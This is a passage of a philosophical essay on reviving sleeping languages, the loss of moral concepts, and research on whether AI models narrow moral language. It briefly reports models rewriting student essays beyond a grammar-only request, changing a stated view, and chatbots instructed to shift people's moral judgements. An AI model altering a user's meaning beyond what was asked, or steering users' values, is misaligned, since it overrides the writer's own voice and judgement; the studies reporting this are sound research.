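When a 2021 study he co-wrote came out, Bascompte said that these languages could not be "recovered" once they had disappeared. McWhorter was nearly as firm in a passage quoted in The Dish's *When Languages Die, They Stay Dead* (2009), where he wrote that Hebrew was the only example of people reviving a language from written texts and raising their children in it. But there was already another, very small example in Massachusetts, where a mother had raised her daughter, then about five, in Wampanoag.

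| Language | Records | Who revived it | Who speaks it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | Bible, law, prayers, poetry, letters, and later novels and newspapers | Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, schoolteachers and settlers in Palestine, from the 1880s | About nine million people, including several million native speakers |
| Myaamia (Miami-Illinois), central United States | Jesuit dictionaries from around 1700; linguists' notes up to the early twentieth century | The linguist David Costa and Daryl Baldwin, a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, from around 1990 | Some families at home; hundreds of other people know some of it |
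| Wampanoag, Massachusetts | A Bible of 1663; deeds, wills and petitions by Wampanoag writers | Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag, from 1993 | A few families, pupils at an immersion school and adult learners |
| Kaurna, the Adelaide plains, Australia | A grammar and vocabulary by two German missionaries, 1840, with some later notes | Kaurna elders and the linguist Rob Amery, from around 1990 | A small group; many more know greetings, songs and names |

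The revival of Hebrew had advantages that no other has had. Its first new speakers were adults who had read Hebrew since childhood, and men from Poland and Yemen who met in a Jerusalem market could already get by in it. The last native speakers of Myaamia died around the 1960s, so Baldwin had to learn the language from documents, with help from Costa's reconstruction of its grammar, before he and his wife could use it with their four children. Nobody had spoken Wampanoag for over a century when Baird began to study it. She learned linguistics at MIT from Kenneth Hale.

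### Hybrids and sleepers

The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that people who revive a language inevitably bring features of their native language into it. In *Revivalistics* (2020), he describes modern Hebrew, which he prefers to call "Israeli", as a hybrid. Its revivers took their words and verb forms largely from Hebrew texts, but most had grown up speaking Yiddish or another European language, and they kept many of its sounds and turns of phrase. For example, Israelis greet each other with *ma nishma*, literally "what is heard?", a Yiddish expression in Hebrew words. Many linguists think he exaggerates, and that modern Hebrew is a Semitic language with considerable European influence. Zuckermann concludes that if Hebrew came back as a hybrid even though many people could already read it, smaller languages will too, and their revivers shouldn't feel ashamed of it.

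Wesley Leonard, a linguist and a citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, objects to outsiders calling languages like his extinct. In *When Is an "Extinct Language" Not Extinct?* (2008), he says that Myaamia had been sleeping. He defines a sleeping language as one that has no current speakers but is documented and claimed by a community as part of its heritage, so people may use it again. He thinks "extinct" wrongly implies that nobody will speak the language again. The word also fits the old story that American Indians were bound to vanish, which makes a Miami child who speaks the language seem either impossible or fake. Bromham and colleagues use "sleeping" too, because many communities prefer it.

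The two men disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Zuckermann himself likes to call dormant languages "sleeping beauties", and Leonard doesn't claim that Miami children talk as their ancestors did in 1700. They differ over what makes a revived language the same language as the old one. Zuckermann compares the new speech with the old and finds that it also descends from another language. Leonard asks whose language it is, and sees no reason why the Miami should have to keep theirs unchanged when English speakers have changed English so much since the Norman Conquest. Leonard's standard seems better for deciding what to call the language, since hardly anybody says that Chaucer's language is extinct.

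Zuckermann's question can't be avoided when the aim is to recover values. Pronouncing an old Hebrew word for a virtue with Yiddish vowels doesn't change the concept. But if a learner attaches an old word to a concept she already has from English, she revives the word without the old concept, and she may never notice.

### Did the old moral words come back with their old use?

In medieval Hebrew, *bittachon* meant trust in God, a virtue that devout people were supposed to cultivate. In modern Israel the word usually means "security", and it appears in the name of the Ministry of Defence. A pious Jew may still use *bittachon* in the older sense and reproach himself for having too little. The older concept is still in engaged use, and a real option for whole neighbourhoods, because religious Jews never stopped living by it, rather than because Hebrew was revived. The revival gave secular Israelis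 the word with a different meaning, and many of them understand the older sense but don't live by it.

The historian Gershom Scholem worried about such words soon after he moved to Jerusalem. In a 1926 letter to the philosopher Franz Rosenzweig, he wrote that people were wrong to believe they had made Hebrew secular. He thought the religious force of the old words was only buried and would one day turn against those who used them so carelessly. On Scholem's view, later speakers can recover a word's old use even after others have used it in a disengaged or altered way. That is possible where the old texts survive and people still pray from them, though it is hard to say what would prove it.

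Some strictly Orthodox communities refused to take part in the revival of Hebrew and still speak Yiddish at home. They regarded Hebrew as the holy language, fit for prayer and study and too good for everyday business. Reviving it as an everyday language damaged something they valued, which had depended on nobody using Hebrew that way.

The Wampanoag record is unusual because Wampanoag people wrote much of it. But its longest text is a translation of the Bible, which the English missionary John Eliot made with Native helpers. A learner who looks up a word for wrongdoing may find it already used for the Christian idea of sin. The deeds and petitions are better evidence of what the writers cared about. In 1752 people at Mashpee petitioned the colonial government in their own language, saying that their land was for their children's children and that they would not give it away, sell it or lend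 it. Baird has explained that the verb for losing one's land also means falling down, as though the ground had gone from under one's feet.

A modern reader can understand the older Wampanoag relation to the land, and Wampanoag learners can plainly make engaged use of it, since they have their own reasons to care about land. For a whole community to live by it, though, the community needs land, which no dictionary can supply. The Mashpee tribe has a reservation of about 320 acres, which it spent years defending in court. The language is a real option within the immersion school and a few homes, but the older relation to the land is a real option only to the extent that the tribe has land.

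Kinship would be a good test for Myaamia. In the older Miami system, people used the same word for a father and his brother. A learner today can discover this from the documents and use the word correctly, which shows understanding. Engaged use would mean that she treats her uncle's advice as a father's, and that he feels obliged to give it. If she uses the word but distinguishes her father from her uncle as sharply as English speakers do, she is using an old word for an English idea. Some households could probably manage the older use, and Miami families also meet at summer programmes for their children. But the tribe's members live all over the United States, many with relatives who know no Myaamia, and an uncle can't fulfil duties he has never heard of. For most members, then, the older kinship duties are something to understand, and possibly to take up with a willing uncle, but not yet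 a real option.

Kaurna has the thinnest record of the four, and nobody from the community was left to fill the gaps. Ivaritji, often described as its last speaker, died in 1929. Where the missionaries' vocabulary lacks a word, the revivers make one or borrow from a neighbouring language, somewhat as the Crow went to the Shoshone for a Sun Dance. People now greet each other with *Niina marni?*, "Are you good?" The words are Kaurna, but their use as an all-purpose hello comes from English. The Kaurna speeches of welcome that open many public events in Adelaide are also a modern form, although the speakers mean what they say about their ancestors' country. This is engaged use of a value in a revived language, but it would be rash to say how closely it matches what someone on the same plain felt in 1830. Much of the older moral vocabulary is on record, but the revivers only partly understand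 it.

The Kaurna custom of naming children by birth order has been revived almost completely. The missionaries recorded the names in separate lists for girls and boys, in which a first-born girl was Kartanya, and some Kaurna families now use them again. The rule is short, and parents can follow it on their own. It is much harder to learn from a word list what a Kartanya owed her younger brothers and sisters.

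## Who can judge whether a lost value was worth keeping?

A Kaurna family that names its first daughter Kartanya can't judge whether an eldest sister's old duties were good, because it hardly knows what they were. Chastity is well documented, and people judge it all the time, but the difficulty there lies with the people doing the judging.

### Judging with the concepts that are left

People's approval of losing a value is weak evidence that the loss was good, because they might have approved just as strongly of keeping it. Most people in a large secular city would probably say that they were better off without chastity, and would mention freedom, equality between men and women, and the misery of girls whose families threw them out. These are good reasons, but they are also the reasons that a society without chastity teaches its children to take seriously. If the older morality had lasted,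 people in the same city might be just as sure that it was right to keep it, and would talk about fidelity and self-command.

Some personal decisions have the same structure. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a mother deciding whether her deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. Without it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man whose friendships and interests owe a great deal to his deafness, and she will love him as he is and be glad she decided against the implant. She will also be glad if she chooses the implant, because she will love the hearing man he becomes. "I'll be glad I did it" therefore supports both choices. Harman thinks that even when such gladness is perfectly reasonable, and not the result of misleading evidence or a mind-warping drug, the choice may still have been wrong.

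In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) disputes Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf but agrees that the reasoning is bad, and adds a crueler case. The writer A. J. Liebling reported that an old clown of the Fratellini family went on French television to explain why good young clowns were so scarce. The clown said that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and that people now disapproved of doing this. He approved of what his father had done, but the act itself had helped to make him someone who would approve. Howard proposes considering the attitudes the son would have had in every relevant future, including those the father ruled out, and a son with uninjured legs would be very unlikely to wish that his father had broken them.

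A society can't properly test whether a lost value was worth keeping, because it would need the opinions of people who would have grown up if the change had never happened. Communities that refused the change are a rough substitute, though refusing it has shaped them as much as the change has shaped everyone else. John Stuart Mill thought we should find out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. For a change of values, those people are the generation that lived through it. Plenty Coups had known both ways of life, but he knew the old one as a young warrior and the new one as a man who had lost it, so his age and his loss could have affected how he compared them.

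People living before the change are no better placed to judge. An English clergyman of 1820, trying to imagine a country that no longer valued chastity, would probably have pictured sex without moral restraint. He could hardly have pictured unmarried couples who take great care over honesty and consent, so he would have condemned something rather different from what actually happened.

People can still judge a lost value, because some facts matter both to those who held it and to those who reject it. A man who believed in duelling and a man who thinks it idiotic can both see a twenty-year-old's death in a duel as a loss. Later critics of a practice that killed or maimed people therefore don't rely entirely on the concepts that replaced it. They rely on those concepts far more when they judge something like a subject's reverence for a king.

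### The case for being able to reconsider

Since a society's approval of its own past is such poor evidence, its members might at least want to be able to reconsider a change of values. This suggests an argument against letting concepts disappear, even when the change looks like an improvement. A whole society can make a mistake, so people should be able to reconsider a society-wide change, and to do that they must understand what they gave up. If the change brings concept loss, they lose that understanding and with it the means of finding out that the change was a mistake. This makes it objectionable in a way that an ordinary change of opinion is not.

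The last premise is the weakest. People who have lost a concept may still understand it as well as ever. The imaginary society of experts on blasphemy, for example, could reconsider at any time whether to let the concept guide its conduct. Disengaged understanding may even suit this task, since a believer has already settled the question.

If Cora Diamond is right, people can apply a concept faultlessly and still miss why it mattered, so a committee of experts might vote against blasphemy laws without grasping what they were voting on. Understanding a concept without living by it also requires someone to teach it and someone to pay the teacher. The premise should therefore say that concept loss puts understanding at risk over several generations. With that change, the argument gives a society a reason to support its historians, but much less reason to keep anyone living by the concept.

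Reconsidering a lost value requires some understanding of what it was, but people can reverse a change in custom just by looking at its results. Suppose a country abolishes its weekly day of rest, finds that everyone is exhausted, and brings it back. Nobody involved has to know what keeping the Sabbath holy once meant, but all they have recovered is a day off.

It is also unclear whether people should be able to reconsider everything. Queloz borrows Williams's example of a man who, in a discussion of business rivals, says that his group could of course have them killed but should rule that out from the start. Something has gone wrong in this man's upbringing, because the thought should never have come up. A parliament that regularly debated whether to bring back slavery would be worse for it, however the votes went. Still, a historian can understand how slaveholders talked about natural masters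 without proposing that anyone reconsider slavery. A society needs some people who can explain the old outlook, and others who can follow the explanation if the occasion arises.

A broader objection is that a society closes off some goods whether it changes or not. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some great goods are incompatible by nature, however well a society is organised. "We are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss", he wrote. A society that arranges courtship around chastity has little room for some of the friendships between men and women that a freer one makes possible, and its members can't reconsider those friendships because they have never had them. If every society involves some loss, loss alone can't make a change objectionable.

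It seems right that a society must lose some values, but that doesn't excuse any particular loss. The society may not have had to give up that value, and even if it had to abandon the practice, it didn't necessarily have to lose the understanding of it. Even if no society could live by two values together, it could still keep books that explain both.

### When losing a concept is a gain

People are sometimes glad to lose a concept, and with good reason. Queloz imagines a teenager who casually uses a derogatory slang word for people of a certain kind. The features the word picks out are easy to see, so he usually applies it correctly, and Queloz is willing to say that he knows things by means of it. As he matures, he comes to think that there is something wrong with tying contempt to those features, and he can no longer use the word in his own voice. Nothing he used to say with it has become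 false. He still understands people who talk that way, but he no longer counts what they know as part of what he knows, and he thinks he is better off without that way of knowing things.

Queloz concludes that an epistemic loss can be an ethical gain. He criticizes the habit, which he finds in Iris Murdoch among others, of describing moral progress as acquiring more and richer concepts. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Queloz (2024) treats losing concepts as equal to gaining them. Anscombe similarly proposed dropping the moral "ought", though she didn't think anyone would lose knowledge by doing so.

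But the young man, like the clown, calls the change a gain after it has happened, and he does so using the concepts he kept. Unlike the clown, he had already judged the word while he was still using it, and he gave it up because of that judgement. The clown approved after his father had broken his legs, and partly because of it. The young man's grandchildren, who have never heard the word, may also be pleased that it is gone, but their pleasure does not make his verdict any stronger.

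The best witnesses about a vanished concept are people who lived by it and gave it up for reasons they could state. The next best are people who understood it equally well and refused to give it up. If the records include both, later people have better evidence than their own relief that the concept is gone.

### A bias towards what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes a passage in which Cohen considers someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to produce a slightly better one. Cohen thought that this person mistreated the first statue by treating it as only a container for beauty. He also thought that people may value a thing because of its special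 relation to them, and that they should accept some things as given. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, quotes his remark that an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" is repugnant and, at the limit, insane.

The bias has limits. According to Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen declined to say how far people should act on this truth when it conflicts with others.

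Cohen's examples include an Oxford college as well as works of art, so his principle can easily be extended to practices such as courtship or a style of singing. It also offers a reply to Berlin. A chaste society's way of courting already exists and somebody would have to end it, whereas the friendships that the society rules out have never existed there. A practice's history may strengthen the case for keeping it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) discusses the intuition that there is more reason to preserve some valuable things, especially historically significant ones, than to produce more of them. A town with a six-hundred-year-old festival seems to have a better reason to keep it going than to found another that will one day be as old.

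The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a similar case about whole outlooks. He argues that people should avoid some radical enhancements of the mind or life span, partly because these would alienate them from what they now value, even if their new values were better. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, notes the similarity to Cohen's argument but doubts that people's outlooks would change as much as Agar predicts. The same doubt applies to forecasts of cultural loss, since people often keep more than expected.

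Cohen and Queloz disagree less than they seem to. Cohen's bias applies only to things that have value, so it gives no reason to keep the teenager's slang word. Nebel likewise says that his own conservatism doesn't support preserving the Nazi Party. Cohen's principle therefore can't be used to judge whether a lost value was worth keeping, only to work out what follows if it was. It is most useful when the old practice and its likely replacement seem about equally good and people have some reason to distrust their taste for the new one. In such cases, those who want the change ought to have to justify it.

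Cohen's principle is much less help after the loss. Nebel imagines that a forgery by the medieval philosopher Averroes has replaced the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, and that someone could recover the original by destroying the forgery. Nebel thinks there would be reason to do so, but Cohen's principle favours keeping the forgery because it exists. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted this consequence and regarded it as a shortcoming.

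Samuel Scheffler's rival version bases the reason to preserve a thing on people's attachment to it. On this view, people who still miss the original have a reason to restore it, but that reason fades as they grow attached to the replacement. Quigley thinks conservative attitudes should fade gradually in this way, and that seems about right for someone who has moved house. The view has an uglier consequence for a people's way of life, because a government that wanted to end it could remove the reason to restore it just by keeping the children away from it for long enough. But attachment may survive that separation. Nebel points out that many people value parts of their heritage that they have never been acquainted with, and the Wampanoag revival began with this kind of attachment.

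### Taken away, given up or unnoticed

How a value disappeared matters, whatever the value was worth. When Kamehameha II abolished the Hawaiian taboos, some of his subjects died fighting for them. Few people today would want to restore the rule against men and women eating together, but someone could be glad it is gone and still think the king wronged the people he forced to change. Conversely, if friendship became shallower from one century to the next and nobody noticed, something good may have been lost without anyone being wronged.

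How a value was lost also affects what later people can infer from the loss. Queloz contrasts confidence in a concept earned by giving reasons with confidence produced by coaxing, cowing or hoodwinking people. People can presumably lose confidence in the same ways. If people who understood a value gave it up after long argument, that is some evidence against it, though their arguments may have been poor. If officials took children away to boarding schools, the grandchildren's lack of interest in the old ceremonies shows only that the policy worked. Many cases fall in between. The Dahalo father who was proud of his Swahili-speaking sons had made a choice, but schools and jobs had done much to shape his options. An unnoticed loss provides no evidence either way, because nobody considered whether the value was worth keeping.

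A government that suppresses a way of life by force also owes something for doing so, even if later generations are content, just as the old clown's contentment didn't acquit his father. It is harder to say what would make amends. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks a related question about whether carers should follow the values a dementia patient used to hold or the patient's present view. The patient is still the same person, so their former values may still bear on their own interests. But the earlier members of a people are dead, and the living are not obliged to want what they wanted.

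Most plausibly, then, the government owes the descendants both the means of recovery, such as land, copies of the archives, money for teachers and the freedom to hold ceremonies, and the choice of whether to use them. The choice matters because imposing the old life on the descendants would repeat the original offence.

Losses that nobody notices usually involve the least wrongdoing, and they may be the hardest to reverse. People often try to record something when they see someone taking it from them, but when a word like "friend" loses a deeper meaning unnoticed, nobody thinks to interview the last person who used it that way.

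### Keeping what later people may want

A community can only guess, using its present concepts, which of its values its descendants will miss. The University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), the summary of a lecture by Scheffler, presents the wish to preserve what we value as a strong reason to care about our successors. But our successors may care about other things, including some that now seem too ordinary to be in danger.

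Keeping records is the easiest precaution, and it works best when the people making them are not too selective. Readers of Homer learned *aidos* from characters who gave reasons and from cases where the feeling was out of place, so a transcript of two neighbours arguing over whether a widow behaved chastely is probably more useful than a definition. It would also help to interview both people who are giving up a practice and people who refuse to, while they still understand it. Even contemptible concepts are safe to record, since a person can understand a slur without using it.

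An archive can't preserve the engaged use of a value, so a majority that has stopped living by the value can preserve it only by leaving alone the minorities that still do. A strict congregation, for example, unintentionally keeps alive a value that the rest of society might one day want to relearn.

Much of the burden of this arrangement falls on the congregation's children. If a state supported such a community to keep the value within everyone's reach, a girl growing up there would be a little like the Fratellini boy, since others would be shaping her for their own purpose and she would quite likely be glad of it later. She would need at least the right to leave and enough schooling to use it. Some children would then leave, and if enough did, the community would lose the value it was supposed to keep.

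## Does AI narrow the moral language people use?

A strict congregation passes on its moral words by using them in front of its children. More than a billion people now get advice, and often whole paragraphs of text, from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If these models use a narrower range of moral concepts than people do, their users may have fewer chances to learn some concepts.

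Discussions of whether AI narrows moral language tend to treat three claims as one: models may express fewer values than people do, people who use models may write more alike, and people's own values may change. Writing more alike is one form of homogenization, a fall in the variety of words, values or views expressed across a population. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a student can hand in an essay that sounds like everyone else's without changing her beliefs.

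### Judging 1,618 quarrels

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares people's moral verdicts and reasons with those of ten AI models, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In a typical post, a parent of two has declined to pay for a brother's graduate school, and the replies disagree about whether the brother or the children should come first.

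The models' training data probably included posts from the forum, and their answers tended to favor the person telling the story. To address both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in neutral language and discarded every version that still read like a forum post. They gave each of the remaining 1,618 dilemmas to every model once per human reply, about thirty times on average. The models were GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Opus from Anthropic, and one each from the DBRX, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

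Software then labelled the values behind each reason, producing 3,783 different phrases. The researchers and five assistants sorted these into 60 values, including autonomy, loyalty and punctuality. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models used their most common values far more often. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% for people.

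Russo and colleagues also measured variety by Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. The score is 0 when every mention is of the same value and 1 when the mentions are spread evenly across all the available values. If there are four values and one takes 70% of the mentions while the others take 10% each, the score is about 0.68. On average, people's reasons scored 0.57 and the models' reasons 0.46.

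The gap in entropy looks much smaller than the gap between 35% and 82%, probably because the entropy figures are averages over single dilemmas. A quarrel about money brings a limited number of values to mind, whoever is answering. The top-ten shares pool all the dilemmas, so they also reflect whether an adviser's values change from one quarrel to the next, and people's values seem to change more.

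The models' verdicts also varied less than people's. The models agreed with people when nearly all the people agreed, but when people split almost evenly, a model often gave the same verdict repeatedly. In those cases, even the pooled verdicts of all the models differed from the human split by about 30 percentage points.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, trace such narrowing to how companies train models. A model first learns to produce likely continuations of a text, which favours common phrasings and opinions over rare ones. Companies then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, which makes the answers more helpful but tends to reduce their variety further.

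### Thirty strangers and one chatbot

Russo and colleagues compared about thirty people with one model answering thirty times. One person answering the same question thirty times would also repeat herself, so the study exaggerates what a chatbot lacks compared with one sensible friend. It is fairer as a comparison between societies, because a million people who consult a handful of systems hear from far fewer advisers than they would if each consulted a different friend.

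The people in the comparison are also an unusual group. They use an English-language forum, are probably mostly Western, and like giving strangers advice. Some of the variety in their comments may be noise, since an irrelevant remark about convenience counts as much as a good point about loyalty. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

The 60 labels can also hide differences in moral vocabulary, a limitation that matters more for lost values. One forum user might write that the poster was stingy and humiliated a brother, while a model might write that the decision showed limited consideration for a sibling's needs. Both replies could count as appeals to consideration, although only the forum user's reply uses thick concepts. The list has an entry for punctuality but none for honour, chastity or piety. Perhaps nobody on the forum appealed to honour,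 or perhaps the sorting put such appeals under "respect" or "integrity". Either way, a model could stop using the concept of honour without changing its score.

### Telling a model to vary its values

The same study tried to close the gap with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, the researchers measured how often people had appealed to each of the 60 values. Before each answer, they drew a random set of values, with common ones more likely to be chosen, gave each value a weight, and told the model to judge the dilemma by that set alone. The instructions did not reveal which verdict people had preferred.

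The average difference between the models' verdicts and people's fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and in the most divisive dilemmas from 31 to 5. The ten most common values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52. The method also worked on 300 new dilemmas, though less well. Models can evidently produce reasons they seldom give unprompted, so the narrow range partly reflects their default behavior.

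The added variety came from people, however. The method needs a large stock of human reasons, and it cannot supply a value that those people never mentioned. For example, no profile built from this forum would lead a model to give weight to chastity.

It is also unclear how much users want this variety. Most people who ask for advice read one answer, so Russo and colleagues made a version that merges several profiles into a single reply. A hundred people compared these replies with ordinary ones. They rated the merged replies somewhat better at reflecting several reasonable views (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time, so companies have little commercial reason to offer them.

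### Growth before connection

A model could express a narrow range of values and still favour the same ones as most people. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied which values take priority when two conflict. They used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums, on careers, friendship, advice from men and advice from women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled each option with the main value behind it, in this example fulfilment and stability, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each choose one option per dilemma without explaining why.

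The researchers sorted the values into four broad groups, and across the forums all three models favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Chen and colleagues see a risk of homogenization because three companies' products favor the same values. This is a risk mainly if human advisers favor those values less. Friends may also say "take the job", in which case the models would be repeating a preference that was already common.

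### Answering for nineteen countries

If a model's usual range is narrow, a user might ask it to speak for another culture. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with a moral questionnaire that people in 19 countries had already answered. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of its 36 statements describes them. Münker gave it to six models (a small and a large version each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) fifty times for each country, with a prompt that named the country and little else.

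Münker concludes that the models flatten moral differences between cultures, but the results vary widely between models. The small Mistral model gave detectably different answers for different countries on only two of the 36 statements. The small Qwen model did so on 34, and its answers were the closest to the human ones overall, ahead of the larger Qwen's. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani note that such role-play often captures a group's average opinion but misses the disagreement within it.

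The figures don't clearly support Münker's further claim that the models represented Western countries better than others. Averaged over all six models, the answers were slightly closer to those of real people in the five African countries than in the five European ones. The match was worst for Japan by a wide margin, and about as poor for Ireland as for Mexico and Peru.

One of the 36 statements is "I believe chastity is an important virtue." Five of the six models answered it differently depending on the country, so they had evidently picked up some information about where people value chastity. But a pollster has that information too, and rating the statement does not require applying the concept to any case, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can make even disengaged use of the concept.

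### Essays that drift the same way

Users can ignore any values a model expresses. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the second group let it write much of the essay. The rest asked it for facts or criticism, or refused to let it write anything.

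The heavy users were about 69% more likely than people who wrote alone to produce an essay that took no side. Their essays were also more alike. They found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. The light users' essays resembled those of people who had no model.

This comparison is weaker than it seems because participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and might have stayed neutral even without it.

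The researchers' other experiment avoids that problem by starting from the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

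The models made large changes that moved nearly all the essays in the same direction, towards a kind of essay no student had written, whereas the students' own changes were small and went in many directions. The models did this even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar correction dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

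When asked to improve the essay in general, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students' own revisions hardly changed the number of pronouns. The models also added adjectives and emotional words, both positive and negative. Abdulhai and colleagues measured meaning, vocabulary, grammar and emotion, but did not count moral words separately. The loss of pronouns may still matter for moral concepts. For example, a student might write, "I'd be ashamed to own a car that chose who got hurt," and an edit might turn this into "ethical concerns remain." The student's sentence makes engaged use of a thick concept, shame, and the edit removes both the concept and the reference to the person using it.

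Professional judgement can shift in a similar way. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 9,000 human reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference with 9,000 that a detection tool classed as AI-written. The human reviewers were more likely to comment on a paper's clarity and relevance, while the AI-written reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility. These are some of the standards of excellence in a living practice, and they survive partly because reviewers apply them. The study doesn't show that the human reviewers had changed their views of what makes a paper good.

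The effect may also depend on where a writer comes from. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) compared Indian and American writers. Abdulhai and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI help pulls prose towards Western norms. An Indian writer who drops a local expression may drop a thick concept with it. But the finding is about style and cultural detail, so it doesn't show how often moral words are lost this way.

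### What rewriting does to moral words

One of these studies of writing did look at moral words, though it began with style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release. The polished texts kept their meaning, but the variance in their writing complexity usually fell, by 21% to 50%.

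Outside the laboratory, writing also became less varied after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in amateur stories on Reddit, local news articles and computer-science abstracts. The share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the decline in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. The abstracts had already been growing more uniform before ChatGPT.

The researchers then analysed 3,641 texts whose writers had filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. They counted words using two dictionaries, one of which sorts moral words under headings such as care, authority and sanctity. In the original texts, how much a writer cared about purity was linked to how often they used words about sanctity. After a model rewrote the texts, that link was no longer detectable. A similar link between caring about fairness and using words about authority also disappeared,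 but the link between caring about purity and using religious words remained intact.

All these links were weak to begin with, and some of those that fell below the usual threshold for statistical significance had hardly changed. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, for example, went from 0.075 to 0.060. The finding also concerns whether moral words still reveal something about the writer, not whether they become rarer. Software that estimated authors' values from their texts tended to rate their moral concerns as stronger after the rewriting than before. A model may make a text sound more moral in general while removing signs of the author's particular morality.

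### A shift that faded within the hour

People can sign a text they don't quite agree with, so changes in their writing are weak evidence of what they care about. To find out whether a conversation with a model changes people's values, researchers have to ask about those values before and after it.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied 200 American adults. Participants read about three people, each facing a dilemma, and wrote advice for them one at a time. One person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying put with a partner. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about values.

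Before responding to the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The researchers had told the models to help people think, but never to recommend a decision or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about the dilemma. Nobody had help with the third dilemma.

After talking to an AI model, people gave more weight to personal values, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the group that only read a text, the shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium, and it was similar for all three models. Most of it came from a greater interest in success and influence, while people's stated concern for others barely fell.

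By the end of the third task, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues also detected no convergence in how participants ranked their values or in the advice they gave, even though participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations. They did end up differing less in how sharply they ranked their values than the group that only read a text. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest convergence.

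A temporary shift can still matter if it comes just as somebody is deciding whether to take the job, but it is not concept loss. Participants could draw on both ambition and loyalty before, during and after the conversation, and only the weight they gave each one changed for a while. It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to AI. Nobody in the study talked to another person, and ten minutes with a career-minded person might have had the same effect. The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

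Chatbots seem to have a longer effect when they are instructed to change people's moral judgements. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which such a chatbot changed people's judgements in five minutes, and the change lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. People usually take much longer than two weeks to lose a value, though, and none of these studies followed the same people through months of ordinary use. None tested models released in the last months of 2026.

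### Finding out about "friend" and "chaste"

Homogenization would matter more for moral concepts if it reached conversation, where children learn most of their moral words. Two findings suggest that it has begun to affect speech, though neither concerns moral words. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and others which found that people were starting to use typical AI wording when they talked. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani mention research in which people softened their accents for voice assistants.

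A method for studying AI's effect on moral words exists. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. About 13% of the words had become significantly more or less common. For example, researchers now write "utilize" more often and "use" less often. Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 older passages and checked which of the changes appeared there too. This helps separate the influence of AI from changes in what researchers write about. A study of moral words would need the same check, because their frequency in books was falling and recovering long before people used chatbots.

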